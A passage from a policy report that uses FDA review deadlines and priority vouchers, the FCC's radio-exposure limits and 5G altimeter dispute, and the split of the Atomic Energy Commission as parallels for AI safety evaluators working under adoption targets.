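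Drug approval is the best-measured case of a safety evaluator working under time pressure. The FDA records when each application arrived and when it approved the drug, so researchers can tell how close the deadline was. Serious mistakes also tend to become public, because the FDA may later add a boxed warning, the strongest warning on a drug's label, or the drug may leave the market. There is no comparable record of which approved AI systems later proved dangerous.

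### Approvals just before the deadline

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before its review deadlines. Of these drugs, 14 percent later received a boxed warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of drugs approved at other times.

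The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, approvals just before the deadline were the norm, not a rushed minority.

Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 percent had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the other 226. Only 28 percent of the drugs were approved near the deadline, though Throckmorton had called that group the vast majority, which suggests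 that the two sides classified the same approvals differently.

The correction cut the ratio between the groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1. The finding rests on few drugs, as the percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs approved near the deadline and 11 approved at other times. If the drugs approved near the deadline had been as safe as the others, about four of them would have had problems, so the excess is about nine drugs in 13 years.

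Even nine drugs can harm many patients. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with about 30,000 additional reports of patient deaths. Doctors and companies file these reports when they suspect a drug, so a report does not prove that the drug caused the death. The researchers also did not attribute the deaths to the deadlines.

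The 2012 study also used more data to check whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. From 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, it estimated how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table gives the results for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline of 1.

| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline (1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
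|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it to 10. Neither month stood out before there were deadlines. The drop in approvals after the 10-month deadline was too small to be statistically clear, but the move of the peak is hard to explain except by the change in deadline. The pattern was sharper for priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline. Their approval was eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and twelve times as likely as in month eight.

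Carpenter and his co-authors then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year, and how many drugs the company had already brought to market. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 32, so the data support a higher risk of withdrawal, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

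### How haste could make a drug less safe

A hurried review can do harm even when approval is the right decision, because reviewers also settle the dose, the warnings and which patients should not take the drug. They do much of this at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications. The inspectors found that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels and made it harder to consult outside experts.

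The 2012 study found some support for this account. The FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee of outside experts about drugs with a deadline than about drugs approved before the deadlines existed. Drugs approved just before their deadline also seemed less likely to go to a committee than other drugs, but this result was statistically clear in only one of two models.

The incentives also favor meeting deadlines over careful review, because everyone can see a missed deadline on the day it passes, while a bad label may take years to hurt enough people for anyone to notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this imbalance between measured and unmeasured work, and here it occurred in an agency whose main job is safety.

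Some staff also complained of pressure to approve drugs. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that surveyed the FDA's medical officers, asked for better protection for them from the industry, Congress and their own senior managers. An advocacy group's survey is weak evidence of how common the pressure was, but it shows that reviewers did not see the deadline as its only source.

### Why bunching is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison

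Studies comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law had conflicting results on safety. Two counts in 2005, one by the FDA's drug centre, found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn had not changed. A 2014 study found that boxed warnings and withdrawals, taken together, had become more common.

Neither answer is strong evidence of the deadlines' effect, because much else changed at the same time. The drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. More staff should have made reviews better, which could hide damage from the deadlines. Safety monitoring also improved, which would make newer drugs look more dangerous even if they were not.

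Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with other drugs from the same years avoids most of these problems. Both groups faced the same law, the same monitoring and roughly the same number of reviewers. The main difference is how close the deadline was when the FDA approved each drug.

The comparison is limited because drugs were not assigned to the two groups at random. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones, in which case drugs approved just before the deadline would be riskier even if nobody rushed. But drugs that missed the deadline should then be riskier still, and the 2008 study found that they did better than the drugs approved just before it. This fits the view that haste was the cause, because the FDA has less reason to hurry once it has missed a deadline. The result is not conclusive, since missing a deadline could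 also mean that reviewers had demanded more data.

The bunching evidence compares one group of drugs with another under the same law, so it cannot show whether the law as a whole made patients less safe. The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA refused, so they cannot show whether haste led the agency to reject good ones.

### Did other researchers find the same thing?

Nicholas Downing and colleagues looked at 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. According to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, their study in *JAMA* found 123 safety events affecting 32 percent of the drugs: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 other safety announcements. Drugs approved near their deadline had significantly more events. This supports Carpenter's finding, and it comes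 from a different team studying partly different drugs.

Five researchers, including the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 study, found no such link among more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997 and launched before 2010. Eleven of the drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. Neither the size of a drug's clinical trials nor how close its approval was to its deadline predicted either outcome, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. The researchers concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems before approval.

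The two studies cover overlapping years but count different things. Almost half of Downing's events were safety announcements, which the FDA economists left out. Their study included no biologics (drugs made from living cells) and had only 41 events, few enough that it could easily miss a real effect. The FDA's critics and defenders can each cite a respectable study, but on balance the evidence favours some deadline effect of uncertain size.

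### Fast reviews and rushed decisions

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied whether drugs with shorter reviews are more dangerous, regardless of when their deadlines fell. She counted reports of serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, adjusting for how many people took each drug, how ill they were, their age and sex, how novel the drug was, and whether it was already on sale abroad. Drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including more hospitalisations and 11 percent more deaths. Once she accounted for review speed, the fees made little difference. If she is right, the harm came from the faster reviews that the fees paid for, not from the money corrupting the FDA's judgement.

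Grabowski and Y. Richard Wang studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and reached a different conclusion in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008). Novel drugs had more serious adverse events, but they found no clear link between review time and safety after accounting for novelty and for "launch lag", the delay between a drug's first sale abroad and its American launch. If a drug has been sold in Europe for three years, the FDA can examine its record of side effects, so a quick review may carry little risk.

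Downing's results make it harder still to blame short reviews. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer safety events, as Pharmacy Times reported. The FDA may decide quickly when the evidence is good. A review can be short without being rushed, so its length is a poor measure of its quality. The bunching studies point to decisions that reviewers made because time was running out, which could happen after three weeks or ten months.

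### The December surge

Some of the pressure on drug regulators does not come from formal rules. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American approvals between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals, about twice the share of an average month, and 21 percent of the others. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia.

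The three economists think drug approvals surge in December because regulators want to finish pending work before a break. The surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs in the earlier months, which fits this explanation. Official deadlines do not explain the surge, because they run from the date of each application and the FDA's financial year ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both the United States and the European Union. The excess was larger when December was unusually busy. The American result held after the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's market, since drugs taken by more people attract more reports. December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also did not seem to be timing their worst drugs for December, since applications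 that should have come due that month produced no extra reports.

The economists made a rough estimate of the deaths involved. American and EU regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reports of adverse effects, so a 20 percent December excess comes to about 18,500 extra reports a year. In the American data 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Other plausible assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. Both figures assume that the drugs caused every reported death and that haste caused the whole December excess, so they show only the possible scale.

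Regulators may have more reason to finish pending reviews by approving drugs than by rejecting them. Cohen and colleagues note that the public judges regulators by how many drugs they approve, and that the FDA cites this number when it asks Congress for money. Nobody can count the injuries that a rejection prevented. Researchers do not have the dates of rejections, however, so rejections may also rise in December.

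This makes the December surge a closer parallel to an AI adoption target than the official deadlines are. No law sets a quota of approvals, and no reviewer loses pay for missing one, but a published count that people regard as a sign of success may be enough to influence evaluators. The parallel is imperfect because the FDA produces its own count of approvals, while an AI testing institute does not produce the count of businesses that use AI. The pressure would apply more directly to a public body that both approves AI tools and reports how many it uses.

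### What patients gained from speed

Faster approval also saves lives, because patients get useful drugs sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh the gains against the harm in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a working paper that they published as a journal article in 2008. They estimated that the user-fee laws were worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug companies and $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers, together equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of 56,000 years of life at the extreme upper limit.

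On these figures, patients gained at least two and a half times as much as they lost. The estimate of the gains is based on drug prices, not patients' health records, so it would overstate the benefit of an expensive drug that works poorly. The estimate of the harm covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. But it also counts all the harm from the withdrawn drugs as an effect of the new laws, even though some of those drugs would have passed a slower review.

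Philipson and colleagues evaluated the combined effect of the deadlines and the reviewers that the fees paid for. The deadlines could therefore have done harm even if the combination was a net benefit. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued in 2008 that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk, as Psychiatric Times reported. If they are right, the extra reviewers accounted for most of the speed, and the deadlines mainly determined when the FDA cut corners.

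Canada's AI strategy similarly combines an adoption target with funding for a testing institute. Its overall effect on safety could be positive even if the target does some damage. But the FDA's fee revenue rises with the number of applications, so its reviewers can keep pace with demand, while the Canadian institute has a fixed $50 million.

AIDS activists had pressed the FDA hard for quicker access to drugs, but not all of them were pleased with the result. One later said, "We have arrived in hell", because drugs with known toxic effects had reached the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

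### Vioxx and the difficulty of admitting a mistake

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is the best-known drug that the FDA approved close to a deadline. It went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its approval fits the pattern in Carpenter's data, but one drug is not enough to show that the deadline was to blame, and the more serious failure came after approval.

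In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order Merck to change the label and had to negotiate the wording, so the new warning appeared only in April 2002. Doctors kept prescribing the drug for more than two years after that.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the agency's structure made such delays likely. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, which he called an inherent conflict of interest. Reviewers who act against a drug have to accept that they may have been wrong to approve it. Graham's office could study the harm and recommend action, but not order it.

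This kind of conflict would exist even in an agency that cared only about safety, with no one promoting adoption or setting targets. AI evaluators could face it too, for instance if a testing institute declared a model's safeguards adequate and then received reports that they were failing.

After Vioxx, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to examine its drug safety system. The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), found that the drug centre had used its growth largely to shorten reviews. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The institute feared that limited resources could stop the FDA from detecting the risks of new drugs in time. It recommended giving the safety office joint authority with the approving office over drugs already on sale. It also recommended more funding from taxes rather than fees.

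In 2007 Congress gave the FDA powers it had lacked when dealing with Vioxx. The agency can now order a company to study a drug's safety after approval and to change its label. It can also require special precautions for a risky drug, such as a central registry of the patients who take it. The same law renewed the fees, allowed the FDA to spend more of them on safety monitoring, and kept the review deadlines.

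These powers reduce the harm from a rushed approval but don't make one less likely. If the FDA misses a danger, it can find and correct the problem sooner than it did with Vioxx, whereas most AI evaluators have no such powers.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a programme that put much more time pressure on drug reviews. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme aimed to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) lists five such priorities, including responses to health crises, affordable prices and manufacturing in the United States.

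The vouchers resemble an adoption target more than the 1992 deadlines do, because the government chose which drugs to speed up based on its goals. Whether a drug is made in the United States or sold cheaply does not affect how long it takes to check its safety. The programme drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. In April 2026 he signed an executive order to speed up psychedelic treatments for mental illness, and the FDA then gave vouchers to three companies developing them.

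The FDA kept its legal standards for approval. Scientists reviewed each drug and made a recommendation, a council discussed it with senior FDA leaders, and the relevant FDA centre made the final decision. Voucher holders also got closer contact with FDA staff and could submit their data in stages, which can save time without losing rigour. But the council involved senior leaders, who had a public promise of speed to keep, in decisions about individual drugs.

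Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). At a public hearing in June 2026, companies suggested improvements to the CNPV programme and several observers criticised it (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*). Experts also questioned how the FDA chose the voucher winners and whether the wider industry benefited (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*).

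The 1992 law had paid for more reviewers along with faster reviews, but the vouchers came while the FDA was losing staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering from a mass exodus in 2025 and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Reviewers who hurried a voucher drug through in two months were unavailable for other drugs, so the programme could also have harmed the quality of reviews for drugs without vouchers.

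In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency has awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still under review. The health department denies that the programme is over and says the FDA is using comments from the June hearing to improve it.

The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them eight months or more sooner than normal. They include a weight-loss pill and the first gene therapy for inherited deafness. But the FDA approved one of the 12, a treatment for pancreatic cancer, on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs.

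Nobody has published a safety record for the voucher approvals, and it is too early for one to mean much. Downing's team followed its drugs for more than a decade, while the oldest voucher approval is less than a year and a half old. Twelve drugs are also too few. If each had the 15 percent risk of severe problems that Carpenter's revised figures give for drugs approved near the deadline, there would be a one in seven chance that none of the 12 had such a problem. At the 5 percent risk given for other drugs, there would still be a nearly even chance that at least one did. Neither a clean record nor a single withdrawal would therefore be enough to tell whether two-month reviews are safe.

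## Telecom regulation: network rollout and radio safety limits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks, is mainly a promoter with a safety duty, unlike the FDA, a safety agency that came under pressure to work faster. The Communications Act of 1934 requires the FCC to make communications service available to everyone in the country, as far as possible. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires it to encourage companies to deploy advanced networks "on a reasonable and timely basis". The FCC also limits how much radio energy people's bodies may absorb from phones and masts.

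Section 704 of the 1996 Act gave the FCC 180 days to finish its rules on radio emissions. It also bars state and local authorities from regulating where mobile masts are placed on the basis of the "environmental effects" of their emissions, if the masts meet the FCC's limits. Courts have read this phrase to include health effects. The law firm Best Best & Krieger writes in *FCC Takes Action on Wireless RF Emissions Standards* that local officials' "hands are largely tied". If parents fear that a compliant mast beside a school will harm their children, the town council can object to its height or appearance but not to its radiation.

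With a single national limit, companies avoid thousands of local disputes about physics that few councils are equipped to judge. But if the FCC's limits are wrong or out of date, no other authority can correct them for individual masts.

### What the limits protect against

Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy to knock electrons off atoms, but strong ones heat the body, as a microwave oven heats food. Scientists agree that enough heating is harmful, but they disagree about whether weaker exposure has other, "non-thermal" effects and whether any of these are harmful.

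The limits the FCC adopted in August 1996 address only heating. They are based on standards from engineering and radiation-protection bodies, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), a federal appeals court ruling on the limits. Laboratory animals began to behave differently when their bodies absorbed about 4 watts per kilogram, and the limit for the public is one-fiftieth of that, or 0.08 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body. A 70-kilogram person may therefore absorb up to 5.6 watts, a small fraction of the heat a resting body produces. Phones have a separate limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram in any one gram of tissue, because they heat a small area.

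The factor of 50 is a generous margin against heating. If a non-thermal effect exists, the margin is little evidence that the limits protect against it, because they are not based on such an effect.

### Seven years to decide on no change

In July 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC formally reassess its radio exposure limits. GAO's *Exposure and Testing Requirements for Mobile Phones Should Be Reassessed* (2012) reports that research had not shown that phones harm health. GAO objected that the FCC could not know whether its limit reflected the latest research. The FCC said it relied on the federal health agencies, none of which had advised a change, but it had never formally asked them for a reassessment. The FCC also did not test phones held directly against the body, where exposure could exceed the limit.

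In March 2013 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether its radiofrequency exposure limits suited children, whether to give the public more information, and whether to change how it tested phones. In August 2019 its chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed keeping the limits, which FCC's *Chairman Pai Proposes to Maintain Current Radiofrequency Exposure Safety Standards* (2019) calls "among the most stringent in the world" for handheld devices. The commissioners adopted his proposal that November and ended the inquiry, according to FCC's *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2020). GAO eventually closed both of its recommendations as "not implemented".

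### What the court found

Environmental Health Trust, a group that campaigns against wireless radiation, and several other petitioners challenged the decision. On 13 August 2021 the appeals court ruled partly in their favour. Two of the three judges found that the FCC had failed to explain why its limits protect people from harms other than cancer.

The petitioners had cited studies reporting damage to sperm and effects on memory at exposures below the limits. The FCC answered mainly with three statements from the FDA, which is responsible for radiation from electronic products. In two of them, the FDA said it had looked at the evidence and found no health problems, but it did not explain why it discounted the studies. The third dealt only with cancer. The judges held that the FCC could rely on another agency's expertise but not on its unexplained conclusions. They also rejected the argument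 that other health agencies had raised no concern, because no one can tell from an agency's silence whether it has examined the evidence.

The gap affected other parts of the decision. The FCC had refused to test phones against the body, arguing that its limits had a large enough safety margin that a phone could exceed them without danger. That reasoning assumes that exposure below the limits is harmless, which was the point in dispute. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about the effect of masts on migratory birds.

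The court rejected the petitioners' challenge on cancer. It accepted the FCC's reasons for discounting a large government study in which rats developed tumours, including that the animals were exposed at higher levels and for longer than people are. It also rejected the claim that the FCC needed to carry out a new environmental assessment.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in part, thought the studies too tentative to require an answer from the FCC. One of the articles listed 31 studies that found no effect on behaviour and 20 that found an effect, which was an improvement in at least four cases. The majority replied that her argument would probably have been enough if the FCC had made it itself and if the studies she discussed fairly represented the evidence. The FCC might therefore have avoided losing if it had explained its reasoning in a few pages.

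### Five years without an answer

The court left the 1996 limits in force and gave the FCC no deadline for its explanation. *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 Environmental Health Trust was still asking the FCC to comply.

On 17 September 2026 the FCC asked for public comments, due by 22 October, on the questions the court had sent back. It promised to give particular weight to experts in health and safety, according to *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026) by ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators. The request did not change any rule. On the same day the Department of Health and Human Services began a wider inquiry, seeking evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields (HHS, 2026).

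The health department has no networks to promote, but it may not be the more neutral of the two. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was one of the lawyers on the petitioners' brief in the 2021 case, a conflict of interest in the wider sense that could bias the department towards finding harm.

The FCC moved faster to loosen a rule that slowed construction. Federal law requires agencies to review the environmental effects of major projects, and in 2025 the FCC proposed requiring this review for fewer masts and satellites. The draft order, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (FCC, 2026), calls the existing rules a "costly and time-consuming barrier". It cites a study, submitted by the wireless trade association CTIA, which estimated that the old rules would cost mobile companies more than $2.2 billion over ten years and delay new services by about five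 months. On 30 September 2026, the commissioners voted to ease the reviews (Stine, 2026, *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers*).

| Task | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the first exposure limits, with a 180-day deadline from Congress | February to August 1996 | 6 months |
| Decide whether to change the limits, with no deadline | March 2013 to November 2019 | 6 years and 8 months |
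| Explain the decision to the court, with no deadline | From August 2021 | Over 5 years, unfinished |
| Ease environmental reviews | 2025 to September 2026 | Under 2 years |

The comparison makes the FCC look faster in 1996 than it was, because it had proposed its limits three years before Congress set the deadline. Still, the order of the four tasks is what Biber's theory predicts. The mobile companies could calculate what each month of environmental review cost them, and they had lawyers to argue their case. Nobody could calculate the cost of a missing explanation, and for five years the FCC faced no penalty for not writing one.

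This does not prove that the FCC's duty to promote networks caused the neglect. The agency has little health expertise, and the health agencies it relies on saw no danger. Reviewing 30 years of disputed biological research is also harder than shortening a permit process. The delay lasted through administrations of both parties, so one president's enthusiasm for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, cannot by itself explain it. The firmest conclusion is that an agency with duties to both promote an industry and keep it safe can neglect its safety duty for years, even after a court tells it to act.

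Theodora Scarato, a petitioner in the 2021 case, offers another explanation in a paper summarised in EHN's *U.S. cell tower & cell phone radiation policy fails public health*. She argues that the FCC defers to the health agencies, none of which has reviewed all the evidence. In 2020 the FDA published a review of research on cancer, but it did not cover the other effects at issue in the case. GAO had found a similar gap in 2012, when the FCC was waiting for advice that it had not formally requested.

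Campaigners now cite the court ruling, which the FCC has not answered, to challenge the ban on local health objections. The FCC is considering whether to override more local rules on masts. In its campaign newsletter *Possible text to include in your Reply Comments*, Wired Broadband Inc. argues that the FCC cannot lawfully override local rules on radio emissions until it has satisfied the court. Whatever its legal merits, the complaint has some force, because Congress took the decision away from local authorities on the understanding that the FCC would make it properly.

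### Are the limits unsafe?

The court found that the FCC had not given adequate reasons, but it left open whether the agency's limits were right, writing that "we take no position in the scientific debate". Limits that have not been properly reviewed may still be sound, but any flaw in them would go unnoticed for longer.

A proper review might even have led the FCC to loosen the limits. GAO noted in 2012 that international bodies had updated their recommended limit in light of new research, and that the new limit, which the European Union uses, could allow more exposure from phones than the American one.

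The best evidence on the health effects of radio waves comes from systematic reviews that the World Health Organization commissioned for its assessment of the subject. One of these, by Ken Karipidis and colleagues in 2024, covered 63 studies of human cancer published between 1994 and 2022. People who used mobile phones had almost the same risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, as people who did not (a relative risk of 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.13). The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The reviewers had moderate confidence that phones do not cause brain tumours. Their confidence was not high partly because much of the research relies on people's memory of how often they used their phones.

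The animal evidence is less reassuring. In 2025 Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and concluded with high certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Another commissioned review found that exposing male animals to radio waves reduced the pregnancy rate of their mates.

Results in rats may not carry over to people at legal exposures. In the US government's study, the rats' whole bodies absorbed at least 1.5 watts per kilogram for nine hours a day, about 19 times the FCC's limit for the public. But an Italian study by the Ramazzini Institute used much weaker exposures, closer to those from a mast, and also reported more heart tumours in male rats.

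In a statement carried by North Texas e-News in May 2026, a group of scientists called the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields maintained that existing evidence shows the 1996 limits fail to protect the public against cancer and other harms. The group exists to make this case, and the paper it cited was by its own members. Human studies, which matter most, do not support so strong a claim about cancer. But the animal results are a good reason to examine the limits and publish the reasoning, as the court asked.

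### 5G and aircraft altimeters

In 2021 the FCC's plans for 5G met opposition from the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate safety agency with strong powers. Passenger planes carry radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves of 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz off the ground. Pilots and automatic systems depend on them when landing in fog.

In February 2020 the FCC decided to open the lower C-band, from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, to 5G. It concluded that the 220-megahertz gap below the altimeter band would protect properly designed altimeters. In October RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation, warned that 5G signals could cause dangerous errors because many altimeters pick up signals from outside their own band. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates air safety, and Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996. In December 2020 it asked for the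 frequency auction to be postponed, but the agency that coordinates the government's use of the airwaves did not pass the FAA's letter on to the FCC. The auction went ahead and raised $81 billion, mostly from Verizon and AT&T.

The companies planned to switch on their networks on 5 December 2021. They pointed out that nearly 40 countries already used similar frequencies without reported interference. The FAA replied that some of those countries had lower power limits or restrictions around airports. It issued orders that barred pilots from altimeter-based landings in low visibility near 5G masts unless tests had shown their equipment was safe.

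Verizon and AT&T postponed the launch twice, by about six weeks in total. Two days before the new date, the heads of the main American airlines warned that the restrictions could disrupt over 1,100 flights and 100,000 passengers on a typical day. Verizon and AT&T then agreed to leave masts near major airports switched off, and launched elsewhere on 19 January 2022. Several foreign airlines still cancelled flights.

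Engineering data settled most of the dispute. The companies told the FAA exactly where their masts were and how strongly they transmitted, altimeter makers supplied test results, and by the end of the month the FAA had cleared about 90 percent of the American commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings. Airlines fitted filters or new altimeters to the rest. The companies raised the power of their networks near airports from July 2023, but promised to keep some limits on their signals around 188 airports until 2028.

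The FAA estimated that refitting planes under its 2023 order would cost up to $26 million, for about 1,000 aircraft that still needed work. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, put the cost to the industry at more than $638 million. Airlines had a reason to estimate high because they wanted someone else to pay, but the FAA's estimate left out planes they had already upgraded.

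The size of the danger is unclear. The FAA received about 420 reports of altimeter problems near 5G masts. It traced about three-quarters to other causes and could not rule out 5G in the remaining 100 or so. No crash resulted, possibly because of the precautions.

The dispute went better than the one over exposure limits in one respect, because the FCC and the phone companies had to address the safety objection. The FAA could restrict flights without the FCC's consent, so they could not leave its objection on file for five years. The FDA is also separate from the FCC, but it was content with the exposure limits and did not press for a review. The FAA's separation from the FCC helped because the FAA was both worried about safety and able to act.

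The process was still inefficient. The tests and maps that resolved the dispute in a few weeks of January 2022 could have come before the auction. By the time the FAA acted, the companies had already paid the government for the frequencies, which made every solution more expensive.

### The next band

The FCC now plans to sell frequencies closer to those the altimeters use. The upper C-band runs from 3.98 to 4.2 gigahertz, where the altimeters' band begins. In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz of it within two years. If the FCC sells the lowest 100 megahertz, the gap between 5G and the altimeters' band will shrink from 220 megahertz to 120.

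The agencies seem to have learned from 2021. In January 2026, the FAA proposed new standards for altimeters so that planes could tolerate signals from the neighbouring band. That year the FCC also reopened the record on the lower band because of the altimeters, and asked about technical rules for both bands. Its amended rules for the lower band took effect on 29 September 2026, according to *FCC Download*, a newsletter from the law firm Nelson Mullins. Law360's *FCC To Kick Off Upper C-Band Auction In Wireless Biz Boost* reports that the FCC is ready to begin the process of selling the upper band.

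The law sets a date for the auction, but replacing altimeters across the whole fleet will take years. The deadline applies only to the sale of the frequencies, so the FCC could meet it and still bar companies from starting service until the planes are ready. This would protect passengers better than a voluntary promise made days before launch.

### Limits from outside the regulator

Ofcom, the UK telecom regulator, enforces radiation exposure limits set by the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific association based in Germany. The UK Health Security Agency advises the government to follow these limits. Since 2021 Ofcom has made compliance a condition of its licences. It also measures radiation near masts, and in tests at 5G sites in 2020 the highest reading was about 1.5 percent of the limit.

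Britain, like the United States, restricts local objections. Under national planning policy, councils in England should not set their own health limits. But British councils have to accept limits from ICNIRP, which, unlike the FCC, gains nothing when a company builds another mast. ICNIRP also revises its guidelines as part of its normal work, most recently in 2020, whereas the FCC has to interrupt its main work to review its own limits.

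The British arrangement has not produced a stricter limit for phones. ICNIRP allows 2 watts per kilogram averaged over ten grams of tissue, which is looser than the FCC's 1.6 over one gram. ICNIRP's critics, like the petitioners against the FCC, complain that its limits take only heating seriously, and they add that its members choose their own successors. Using an outside body can remove a regulator's conflict of interest, but that body can still be wrong, and it can be harder to hold to account. American campaigners could take the FCC to court because a federal agency has to give reasons for its decisions, while ICNIRP is a private association with no such duty to the British public.

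## Agencies split to separate promotion from safety

A government can also deal with a dual mandate by splitting the agency into one body that promotes the industry and another, with its own chief and budget, that keeps it safe. The United States and Japan have tried this in nuclear power, and the United States has also tried it in offshore oil. In aviation, Congress rewrote the agency's duties but did not split it. Many AI evaluators work in departments that promote AI, so splitting them off is an obvious proposal, and these four cases are the best evidence of what it would achieve.

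### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both build up a civilian nuclear industry and license its reactors. Critics said it promoted nuclear energy at the expense of regulation, according to an EBSCO reference article.

The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In tests on a small model in 1970 and 1971, most of the water never reached the core. At public hearings over the next two years, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's safety criteria. The official in charge of developing reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, and he preferred to spend it on a new type of reactor the AEC was eager to build.

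On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in an official history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so the promoters no longer decided which safety questions to study.

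The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the agency's early record was poor. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The NRC did not make sure that other plants learned from this. In March 1979 much the same sequence of events melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC. It also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected wider safety problems.

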